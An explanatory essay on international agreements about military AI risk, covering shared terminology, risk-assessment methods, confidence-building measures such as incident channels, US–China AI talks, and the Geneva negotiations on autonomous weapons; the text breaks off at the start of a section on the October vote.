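# International agreements on military AI risk: common terms, common assessment methods, non-proliferation and the problem of non-state actors

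## What the proposed agreements would cover and where talks stand

International agreements on military AI risk are commitments between states about how they describe, test, use and share AI-enabled military systems, meaning any weapon, sensor, planning tool or command system that relies on AI for part of its function. No treaty in force explicitly addresses these systems. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but have given other military AI systems serious attention only since about 2023. Much of the debate over what states should agree on, and in what order, can be organized around a short list that Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, proposed in April 2024.

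*Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, an essay by Shanahan for the law blog Opinio Juris, ranks military AI systems by risk on five levels. Shanahan was the first director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's pathfinder programme for fielding AI, and then of its Joint AI Center. The essay ends with a single sentence suggesting that such a ranking could "potentially" lead states to agree on a risk lexicon, a risk-assessment methodology, principles of AI assurance, and AI non-proliferation. Shanahan does not specify who would negotiate, in what forum, or whether the results would be binding, though the essay calls a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons highly unlikely and presents the ranking as a form of voluntary self-regulation.

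The four items would require quite different things of states. A risk lexicon is an agreed list of terms and definitions for what can go wrong with military AI. Without one, two governments that promise strict controls on "high-risk" weapons may have promised different things, since one may count an automated air-defence battery as high-risk and the other may not. A risk-assessment methodology is an agreed procedure for sorting systems into risk classes, which sets out the questions to ask about a system and how the answers determine its class. Shanahan found no formal scheme of this kind for military AI, in the United States or internationally. Shanahan uses "AI assurance" to mean technical testing combined with the tenets of "responsible AI", which are several militaries' own published ethical commitments.

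Non-proliferation means keeping military AI, or what is needed to build it, from actors judged dangerous. Shanahan wrote that this applies "especially" to "state or non-state actors" that do not comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of war. These are only the most pressing cases, but they include states as well as the terrorists and militias that discussion tends to focus on. Rivals can write a shared lexicon even if each thinks the other breaks the law. But an agreement to withhold technology from states that break the law of war requires someone to decide which states those are, and governments that accuse each other of war crimes will not agree on that.

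Shanahan developed the ranking with others. It began as a model by R.S. Panwar, a retired Indian lieutenant general. People from various countries with military, diplomatic, intelligence, legal and weapon-design backgrounds then refined it in Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, often former officials. This is some evidence that people from different armed forces can work on one scheme together. However, they were not speaking for their governments, and it is much easier to agree on a draft when no one has to apply it to their own arsenal.

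### Basic terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. The Israeli Harpy is a fairly clear case. Its crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects a type of radar signal it is programmed to look for, then dives on the source. The crew chooses the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar the Harpy attacks.

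Three rules of IHL matter most here. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, so a crew launching a Harpy needs good grounds to believe that it will not mistake a civilian airport's radar for an air-defence one. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Attacking a military radar on the roof of an apartment block may therefore be unlawful, even though the radar is a military objective. Precaution obliges attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. When a weapon picks its own target, the crew has to do most of this before launch, based on predictions about what the weapon will encounter.

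A decision-support system advises people on military decisions but does not apply force. Project Maven's early software, for example, marked vehicles and people in drone video for human analysts. The same three rules apply to a commander who acts on such advice. The danger comes from how people use the output, since a tool that proposes targets quickly can also reduce the time people spend checking them. Shanahan's scheme first sorts systems into weapons and decision support. The diplomatic forums divide along nearly the same line, and some of them exclude decision support.

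Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) covers the checks a system goes through before and during use. Verification roughly means checking that engineers built the system to its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions they will face. A Harpy could pass verification by recognising every signal on its list, yet fail validation if civilian radars in the area of operations emit similar signals. Shanahan describes the American practice as a sequence of simulations, developmental and operational tests, exercises and limited deployments that teach the military the limits within which a weapon behaves as expected. For autonomous weapons, Pentagon directive 3000.09 adds reviews by senior leaders before development and again before fielding.

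The remaining terms come from diplomacy. A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of war by misunderstanding, usually without limiting any weapon. In a 1988 agreement, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least a day's notice of long-range ballistic missile launches but did not give up any missiles. Arms control limits weapons, as when the parties to the 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Convention renounced anti-personnel mines. Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of the means to make it, to new holders. It can happen without smuggling or theft, as when Israel sold the Harpy to China in the 1990s.

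### The forums and their legal weight

The longest-running talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 UN treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms. A new protocol on autonomous weapons would bind the states that ratified it, so this is the one established forum whose work could readily become law. An expert group has led the talks since 2017. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the group's task for 2024–26 as formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding beforehand whether the instrument would be binding. The consensus rule lets any one state stop the process. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft that delegates reviewed and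 revised at each session. It opens with a working characterisation of the weapons, then covers the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, other compliance measures, and accountability.

Some of what Shanahan suggested is therefore already under discussion in Geneva, at least for autonomous weapons. The delegates' long sessions on the characterisation are lexicon work. Bruun and colleagues think the seemingly technical disputes reflect each state's interest in which of its weapons a future instrument would leave unrestricted. The talks have not yet led to treaty negotiations. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the November 2026 conference of the convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributed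 this outcome to American and Russian opposition.

In 2019, the expert group agreed on eleven guiding principles, two of which overlap with Shanahan's later list. Under one, anyone who builds emerging technologies into a weapon system should assess the risks and take steps to reduce them at every stage, from design through testing to deployment. Under the other, states that develop or acquire new weapons using emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons should consider physical security, safeguards such as protection against hacking and false data, and the risks of proliferation and of terrorist groups acquiring the weapons.

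These principles carry political weight because the group works by consensus, so China, Russia and the United States all accepted them. But they are not law, and they require little. The principle on risk assessment prescribes no method, so a state that runs a private checklist satisfies it as well as one that publishes its scores. It also refers to weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only advises. The principle on proliferation calls for states to consider the risk when they build or buy weapons, but it neither forbids sales nor sets up a common list of barred recipients. It mentions terrorist groups but has no specific provision on states that violate IHL, the more contentious half of Shanahan's fourth item.

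Delegates in Geneva concentrate on IHL and have spent little time on proliferation. States discussed it more freely in May 2025, when 96 of them attended two days of informal consultations on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly in New York. Bruun and colleagues report that many welcomed the chance to discuss the weapons' spread to non-state actors, as well as human rights and uses outside armed conflict such as policing. Some also prefer the Assembly because it includes every UN member and can decide by vote. Most still wanted the Geneva talks to remain the main forum.

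Two initiatives outside the UN cover military AI as a whole, including decision support. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, companies and researchers. Shanahan, Panwar and three colleagues presented their risk framework on a panel at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. The summits issue non-binding documents that states may endorse. Neither the United States nor China signed the document at the third summit, in February 2026. The first summit also created an independent commission, which published its recommendations, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025.

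The other initiative is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in its present form in November 2023. States that endorse it accept as policy that their military AI should have well-defined uses, undergo rigorous testing throughout its life cycle, and allow people to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration comes closer to Shanahan's principles of AI assurance than anything else governments have endorsed. It provides for no inspectors or penalties, and China and Russia were not among its initial endorsers.

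The UN General Assembly took up the wider subject in December 2024 with resolution 79/239, which is non-binding. It asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect governments' views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. Thirty-one states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. Bruun and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons than on other military AI. That seems right, and it affects how soon any broader agreement could be reached. Guterres's report of June 2025 lists eleven priorities for further dialogue, including common understandings on definitions and terminology, as well as transparency and confidence-building measures. The report also quotes a complaint that initiatives outside the UN, such as the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration,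 risk fragmenting the effort.

In December 2025 the Assembly followed up with resolution 80/58, which called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, open to all states, the Red Cross, industry, academia and civil society. The vote was 167 to 5, with Israel, Russia and the United States among those opposed. Delegates were to share further views on Guterres's conclusions, but not to negotiate. Bruun and colleagues judge that many 2025 discussions of AI and security were still exploratory, aimed at agreeing on terms and identifying concerns, and had not yet turned to concrete remedies. Supporters of Shanahan's list could see this as progress on its first item, while those who want binding limits could see it as delay.

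### The official US–China talks

Officials from the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement includes no means of verification and does not define human control, so it leaves open how far AI may be used in early warning or in preparing the options that a president sees. It still records the only substantive point about military AI on which the two countries' leaders have agreed.

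Formal discussion then lapsed for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026. It resumed after President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing that month, when the two sides agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China's announcement gave no agenda, but the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors. This is non-proliferation in Shanahan's sense, except that it leaves out lawbreaking states and covers civilian models, which armed groups might put to military use, instead of weapons.

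Chinese scholars quoted in the same article proposed other items. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed narrow topics, including a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, which is close to the first half of Shanahan's list. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wanted to extend the nuclear understanding to Britain, France and Russia and add detailed procedures for risk assessment. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanging evaluation methods but warned that China would not accept being brought into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. None of the three speaks for the government, but Cai's condition is relevant because most published schemes for assessing military AI, including Shanahan's, draw heavily on American practice.

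The dialogue has since progressed slowly. Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) reports that US and Chinese officials discussed trade and AI in New York on 20 September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 24 September China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the trade-consultation mechanism. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September that, during Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Such a channel is a traditional confidence-building measure.

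*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the official US and Chinese texts describe the arrangement in different terms. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council confirmed an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The difference comes from Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence" and may not matter in practice. But if "super intelligence" covers only the most advanced models, as the phrase would suggest to most readers, the two sides have set up a channel without agreeing on which incidents it covers.

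According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in November that the coming round of talks in Shenzhen would include sharing testing methods and setting up the direct alert channel. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that no public document explained who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what the side receiving an alert should do. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument, from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. This is a practical argument for a lexicon, since the two governments have already agreed to build the channel.

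### Four views of what should come next

People who follow these talks disagree about what states should do first, or whether they should do anything. Shanahan, and in part Xiao, think governments should begin with common terms and assessment methods, because rivals can agree on those without giving up a weapon. Others put binding limits first. Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross both called for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons in May 2025. A third view is that no new agreement is needed, because existing law already covers these weapons and states only have to work out how it applies. A fourth view puts less weight on rules among responsible militaries than on keeping the technology from dangerous actors, which is how Bessent described the purpose of the talks with China. A single government can hold more than one of these views. The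 United States voted against both General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI in December 2025, and less than ten months later it agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

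## The case for agreeing on terms and methods before rules

The case for starting with terms and methods rests on two claims. First, rivals who will not give up a weapon may still accept measures that prevent accidents and misunderstandings, because neither side wants an accidental war. Second, states cannot check each other's compliance with a limit until they agree on what the limit covers. Suppose two states agree to keep autonomous weapons at least 50 kilometres from their border, but one of them does not count a drone as autonomous if an operator can veto its attacks. That state can fly the drone along the border and believe it is complying, while its neighbour sees a violation.

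Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre developed the first claim in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They proposed confidence-building measures "constructed around the shared interests that all countries have in preventing inadvertent war". They argued that a military that fears its rival will field AI first may cut its own testing short, and that the rival may do the same for the same reason. They also worried that machines would follow their programming in a tense encounter, whereas a human officer would understand that an order to defend a territorial claim is not an order to start a war. Current models interpret such orders far better than those of 2021, but a rival watching an autonomous system still cannot tell whether anyone intended what it did.

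### How a shared term could help with a stray drone

On 18 October 2026 a Ukrainian drone crashed in northern Lithuania and damaged a moving car, though the person inside was unharmed. Ukraine apologised the same day, said Russian electronic warfare might have diverted the drone, and offered information to help establish what had happened, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukraine apologises after drone crashes in Lithuania* (2026). The head of Lithuania's crisis centre said air-raid alerts came late because the military was still assessing whether the threat was real.

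Lithuania supports Ukraine and had little reason to suspect an attack. A rival could have mistaken the same flight for one. *Trust by Design?* (Marijan, 2025) describes a case in which a classification error causes an autonomous drone to leave its assigned zone, and the other side takes the move for the prelude to a wider attack.

Suppose states A and B both patrol a disputed border. One of A's surveillance drones navigates by recognising landmarks when its satellite signal fails. It mistakes one valley for another and flies ten kilometres into B.

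The two states first need a term for this. If they have agreed only on "malfunction", A may decide that it has nothing to report, since the software ran as written. Horowitz and Scharre point out that an autonomous system can, without malfunctioning, do something its commander would not have wanted. A more useful term would cover any departure from the area the commander assigned, whatever the cause.

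With that term, A and B can define a category of incident. They might agree to report any uncrewed aircraft, armed or unarmed, that strays more than five kilometres over the line. Without a threshold, A's duty officer has to decide whether reporting each flight is worth embarrassing the government, and will probably say nothing.

The category then requires A's officer to call a named counterpart in B within, say, fifteen minutes and report the type of aircraft, whether it is armed, its last known heading, and whether A can still recall it.

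B's commander can now compare the call with the radar picture. If A reported one unarmed drone and the radar shows one drone on a steady course with nothing behind it, an error looks more likely than an attack. If three more drones follow, the commander knows the call was false or incomplete.

This last step is the weakest, because A could make the same call to cover a spying mission. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling real failures from hostile acts. Sun made the proposal in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a November 2025 written exchange among American and Chinese members of a Track II dialogue. Sun also suggests that militaries log every case in which a system's decision differs sharply from what they expected. Such logs would help B most during the crisis, when A would be least willing to share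 them.

Investigators can sometimes work out the cause on their own, but it takes time. As Kaleva's *Rajavartiolaitos* (2026) reported in September, Finland's border guard concluded that a drone had probably come from Russia and that its operators had lost control of it. By then the drone had run out of fuel and fallen into the sea.

Notices can also fail to reach the people who need them, even between allies. Xinhua's *S. Korea-U.S. communication error leads to near-interception of U.S. drone* (2026) reports that the US military texted a South Korean corps official about a drone flight near the border with North Korea. The official assumed the drone would fly low, which the corps could approve by itself, and told no one higher up. It flew higher than expected, and South Korean forces prepared to intercept it. Because the official put the flight in the wrong category, the incident gives some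 support for agreeing on categories beforehand. It also shows that agreed wording is of little use without a formal route for the message. None of these three reports attributes the incident it describes to AI, so they are evidence about drones and notification in general.

### The measures on offer

Horowitz and Scharre described thirteen measures for study and debate, without endorsing any in particular. Some, such as Track II talks and direct dialogue between militaries, would only start conversations. Others concern testing, including public statements of its importance, openness about how a military tests, and common international standards. Two apply to nuclear weapons: human control over every launch decision, and no nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines or aircraft that are meant to return.

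Their most developed proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", based partly on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near other countries' forces, and could also include a hotline and the sharing of information about deployments in disputed areas. Other states can observe a drone's behaviour even though they cannot inspect its code. For example, if every state declared that its autonomous ships would fire only when fired upon, other navies could observe whether the ships followed that rule. The proposal is a partial exception to the claim that limits must wait for shared definitions, since a rule about visible conduct requires fewer agreed terms than a rule about software.

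The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN, took the idea to governments. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022) set out a plan to map the risks first and then look for measures to address them. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) provided the map, separating risks in the technology itself, such as safety failures and poor interaction between people and machines, from risks to global security, such as escalation and proliferation.

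In May 2024 UNIDIR asked delegates from selected states in every UN regional group to score possible measures from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for political acceptability and for expected impact. Some of the average scores appear below, taken from Puscas (2024), a final report also called *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
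| Publish best practices for testing, voluntarily | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold talks between militaries on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for specific high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Hold expert talks on safety terms and standards | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates found talks on terminology acceptable, but no more so than principles for high-risk uses, which might include promises not to use AI in certain ways. They also expected the principles to achieve more. This does not fit well with the idea that terminology is the easiest place for governments to start. However, the sample was a small workshop group, and Puscas calls the results illustrative, so a gap of a tenth of a point means little. Delegates also recalled that states had developed confidence-building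 measures for outer space without agreeing on what a space weapon is.

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, replied to Sisson with a list of proposals for the United States and China. Several closely match the steps in the drone example. Kahl suggests a joint taxonomy of failures and incidents, sorted by Sisson's methods of ranking risks, and definitions that separate intentional from accidental disruption or destruction. The two teams in the dialogue had already written parallel glossaries, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Under his proposals, both countries would follow standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform causes unintended effects, and would protect official channels against faked voices and texts. They would also exchange their principles for testing and how they document it, but no code.

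Kahl also wants each side to give notice of peacetime exercises that involve AI-enabled systems, such as drone swarms, and to share safety lessons afterwards. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, wants states to adapt Europe's rules on military transparency to AI. Those rules rely on things people can count, such as 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks. Kahl concedes that an observer can hardly tell a drone or satellite that runs AI from one that does not. A duty to announce "AI-enabled" exercises would depend heavily on an agreed definition, so in this case the claim that terms must come first looks right.

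Kahl's list was meant to be modest, but it mixes definitions with two rules. The first would require a human to authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime, and the second would bar each side from using AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command. Governments have not followed the proposed order either. Washington and Beijing agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 before publishing any definition of an incident.

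### Whether the measures need trust

Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, explains the rivalry as a security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. When one state arms to protect itself, others cannot be sure of its intentions and arm too, leaving all of them less safe. Xiao's example, in a contribution to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), is American export controls, which Washington describes as protecting national security and Beijing sees as an attempt to contain China. Xiao concludes that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable way forward, and that the two sides should mark off the areas too sensitive for cooperation, stop enlarging them, and work together on less sensitive matters such as safety principles. Xiao suggests starting with a technical discussion about how to rank risks, because it could reduce misperceptions.

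Irma Argüello, who chairs the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, thinks states can begin with much less trust. In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, Argüello (2026) argues that without cooperation, states may not know what others are deploying, what has failed, or whether a failure was deliberate. The first goal should therefore be "practical predictability", which serves each state's own security whatever that state thinks of the others. Argüello's minimum package includes a shared vocabulary and incident channels with points of contact and agreed procedures. These would be worth setting up early, since "the worst time to build communication channels is during a crisis".

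Argüello adds that most states will buy military AI instead of building it, and may depend on a foreign company for updates and data. In the drone example, if A bought its drone abroad and the supplier can change the software remotely, A may be unable to explain why the drone strayed. An agreed form for reporting incidents would not help much until A had the right to audit what it bought.

The historical evidence supports Argüello on trust, though it also shows that such measures may achieve little. Horowitz and Scharre note that border agreements between India and China did not prevent the clashes of 2020. But both armies generally avoided firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and this restraint probably kept the death toll down. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued.

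### Whether modest steps replace limits

*Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) presents such measures as a way forward while talks on military AI are deadlocked. Some governments worry that the measures will replace a treaty. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, the Non-Aligned Movement and a separate group of ten delegations said that confidence-building must not replace binding law. Pakistan argued that the measures are meaningful in the context of binding rules.

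Britain replied in 2023 that a treaty alone could not adequately mitigate the risks, that the measures do not rule one out, and that states would need them to implement one. Even if all of this is true, the worry remains, because diplomats have limited time and a government under pressure to act can point to a small step. Puscas observed that what states said about the measures matched their existing positions on a treaty. One would expect this whether treaty opponents were using the measures to stall or sincerely thought them more useful.

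Supporters answer that voluntary measures can "start small" and develop into formal rules, as Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop report with contributors from AI companies and universities. Europe's experience offers some support for this. In 1975, 35 states agreed, on a voluntary basis, to notify each other of major military activities and invite observers. A 1986 agreement added on-site inspections to verify such measures, and a 1990 agreement kept the inspections and added yearly exchanges of military information. But the 1990 agreement came as the Cold War was ending, and better relations may explain it just as well as the earlier measures do.

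Other measures have declined. States' reports under the Biological Weapons Convention have been few and inconsistent, which Puscas attributes more to unwillingness than to a lack of staff. The UN's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters found that measures tend to lose participants when they stand alone, and weaken when states abandon the agreements behind them. In its interim findings, in *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), the board recommends using measures for new technologies to complement existing frameworks, not to replace them. This evidence supports pursuing modest steps and limits at the same time. It gives little reason to expect modest steps to lead to limits without a separate political push, and it does not show that modest steps have prevented a treaty.

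### Whether openness about testing helps an adversary

The other objection is that a state that explains how it tests its weapons may reveal where they fail. Kahl accepts that the transparency needed to build confidence may create real or perceived vulnerabilities and raise fears of espionage. The usual reply is that states can share their test procedures and withhold the results. American practice offers a precedent, since the US military encourages other countries to review the legality of new weapons but does not release its own reviews of particular weapons.

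Horowitz and Scharre themselves raise a second danger, which that reply does not address. A rival that learns to test better will field weapons that work better. They leave governments to decide whether to fear an adversary's reliable AI more than its unreliable AI. Shoker and colleagues are more optimistic, because they see safety research as separate from performance research and companies already publish some of their safety work. The distinction makes sense for a chatbot that knows nuclear physics but refuses to help build a bomb. It is less convincing for weapons, since better testing might keep a drone inside its assigned area, making it both safer for the neighbours and more useful to the military that owns it.

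The UNIDIR scores suggest that governments are more comfortable with openness in general than with openness about their own weapons. Publishing best practices for testing scored 3.5 for acceptability, while publishing even high-level information about how they review the legality of AI-enabled weapons scored 3.0.

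## The case for binding limits first

Supporters of a treaty object to starting with terms and methods because militaries have kept building autonomous weapons throughout the years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Stop Killer Robots campaign and a group of states including Austria, Brazil and Mexico want negotiations on binding law to begin now, with delegates settling the remaining definitions as they go. In August 2026 the ICRC's president and Guterres urged states to "move beyond incremental discussions towards decisive action", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

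Supporters of binding limits worry mainly that delay will let military practice set the rule. An army that fields an autonomous weapon has to decide for itself how long the weapon may search, over what area, and for which targets. Once it has bought the weapons and trained crews to use them, it is unlikely to accept a limit that rules them out, and it can cite its own conduct as evidence of what the law allows. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, transcript). It added that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not resolve anything the experts had failed to resolve.

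The precedent supporters cite most is the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which banned those weapons before their use became widespread. It only partly fits autonomous weapons, because they "are already a reality", as the ICRC acknowledges in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The precedent is more persuasive for the kinds that few armies rely on yet, which are also the kinds the ICRC most wants to ban.

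### Prohibit some weapons, regulate the rest

The ICRC proposes that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, an approach many states support. The first ban would cover weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately predict, which could include a weapon that kept learning after launch and changed what it treated as a target. The second would cover weapons that target people directly, such as a drone that attacked anyone its sensors classified as a soldier. For other autonomous weapons, the rules would limit the targets, the area and duration of use, the scale of an attack, and the situations in which armies may use them.

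Either part needs a description of the weapons it covers, and the Geneva expert group, formally the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), has one. Its *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's draft of 18 December 2025, describes a combination of weapons and other technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A system still counts if a person sets the parameters of its targets, or if it can be used without killing anyone. The draft also allows for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later, so a state that accepts the description can still try to exempt its own weapons.

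The group revised the wording before adopting its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A United Nations transcript records the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explaining the new version shortly before its adoption. The new version classifies a system by what it "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a ship's air-defence gun with a fully automatic mode would count even if its crew normally approved each shot.

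The final version leaves out attacks in which people choose the specific target and the timing, such as a crew firing a guided missile at one particular tank. It covers weapons like the Harpy, which select their own targets from a class that people have chosen.

This partly answers those who want to agree on terms first, because rivals agreed on a description while working on the content of a possible instrument. But they agreed to less than it may seem. Turkey stated for the record that the description did not prejudge future understandings, that the report created no new legal obligations, and that its references to human control set no standard beyond existing law.

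The December draft combines the two parts. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. They should ensure that people can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself, and that it cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention. Before deployment, they should review its legality, test it in realistic simulations and train its operators.

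Much of the first part repeats existing law, since IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC called a later draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked for two additions. One was a ban on weapons triggered by a person's presence. The other, which had appeared in earlier drafts, would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

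The second addition addresses the risk that a target's status will change before an autonomous weapon reaches it. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it is carrying troops, but if the bus returns to civilian service before the weapon arrives, the weapon may strike commuters. A tank does not change status in this way. The restriction would put an army at a disadvantage, because enemy forces also fight from houses and move supplies in ordinary lorries, and the army would need other weapons to attack those targets.

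The September report included neither addition, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The article reports the ICRC's complaint that the final text also dropped the ban on unpredictable weapons, despite broad support for it. Austria said that a few delegations had pressed for major changes at the last minute. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but still considered the text enough to start negotiating, as the ICRC had said of the earlier draft.

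### Can a risk score respect an absolute duty?

There is also an objection of principle to governing military AI by ranking its risks. A common risk score multiplies the likelihood of a harm by its severity, each rated from one to five. Suppose a drone that hunts soldiers sometimes fails to notice that a soldier is surrendering. Assessors might give this a severity of five and a likelihood of two, for a score of ten. The army then shortens the drone's missions, which lowers the likelihood to one and the score to five. If the army accepts anything below eight, it can now use the drone, even though the drone may still fail to notice a surrender.

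The method allows an army to accept the killing of surrendering soldiers if it is rare enough. But some duties under IHL have no threshold below which a breach becomes acceptable. A commander may not direct an attack at civilians, or at a soldier who has clearly surrendered, no matter how great the military gain or how rarely it happens. A commander also may not order that there be no survivors.

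Risk has a place in the law, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. Proportionality is itself a trade-off, and even the absolute duties allow for honest mistakes. The rule on surrender protects a person whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as out of the fight, so a soldier who fires through smoke at someone with raised hands has not necessarily broken it. The drone is harder to excuse because its users know before launch that it cannot reliably recognise surrender, and they have not arranged for anyone else to check.

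One reply is that assessment can apply only to what a prohibition does not forbid. Lawyers first decide whether a weapon or planned use is forbidden, and if it is, no score can make it permissible. Assessors then rank the rest to decide how much testing each needs, who must approve it and what limits to set. The December draft has roughly this structure, with legal reviews and testing subordinate to its prohibitions.

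*Target profiles* (2020), by the British disarmament organisation Article 36, uses "target profile" to mean the conditions under which a weapon will apply force. The Harpy's profile is a radar signal that matches one on its list. The Harpy passes both of the tests that the ICRC wanted to add, because people do not trigger it and a military radar is a military objective by nature.

The Harpy homes in on radar signals, and whether its effects can be anticipated and limited depends on the mission. The crew can be fairly sure what it will hit over a desert where the only radars belong to an air-defence brigade, but may have no idea over a busy port, where civilian ships may emit similar signals. To tell the two cases apart, lawyers need to know how well the Harpy distinguishes signals, which radars are operating nearby and how long it will circle. A risk assessor would collect the same facts.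 The prohibition takes precedence, but nobody can apply it without doing some of the assessment.

Suppose engineers give the same airframe a camera and a new target profile, a person carrying a rifle. A scoring scheme alone might still permit this version after enough tests, for short missions in unpopulated areas, with a general's approval. The ICRC's rule would prohibit it even with that approval. A wounded soldier or a shepherd may also be carrying a rifle and so fit the profile.

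The reply therefore works for the Harpy, provided that states have agreed on the prohibition, but it doesn't settle which prohibitions they should adopt. To choose them, the ICRC relies on risk too. In its June paper, it defines the banned weapons as those that pose "an unacceptable risk of violating IHL". In its working paper, it finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" where using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. An army that expects to fight on a front line that civilians have left might dispute this forecast about a whole class of weapons. A ban would stop that army from reopening the question for each weapon and each battle. Supporters see this as the main benefit, since an army at war has strong reasons to judge its own weapons leniently.

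### The October vote and the Geneva conference

Treaty supporters had aimed for the CCW's five-yearly review conference in November 2026. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate based on the expert group's text, including 66 parties to the CCW.

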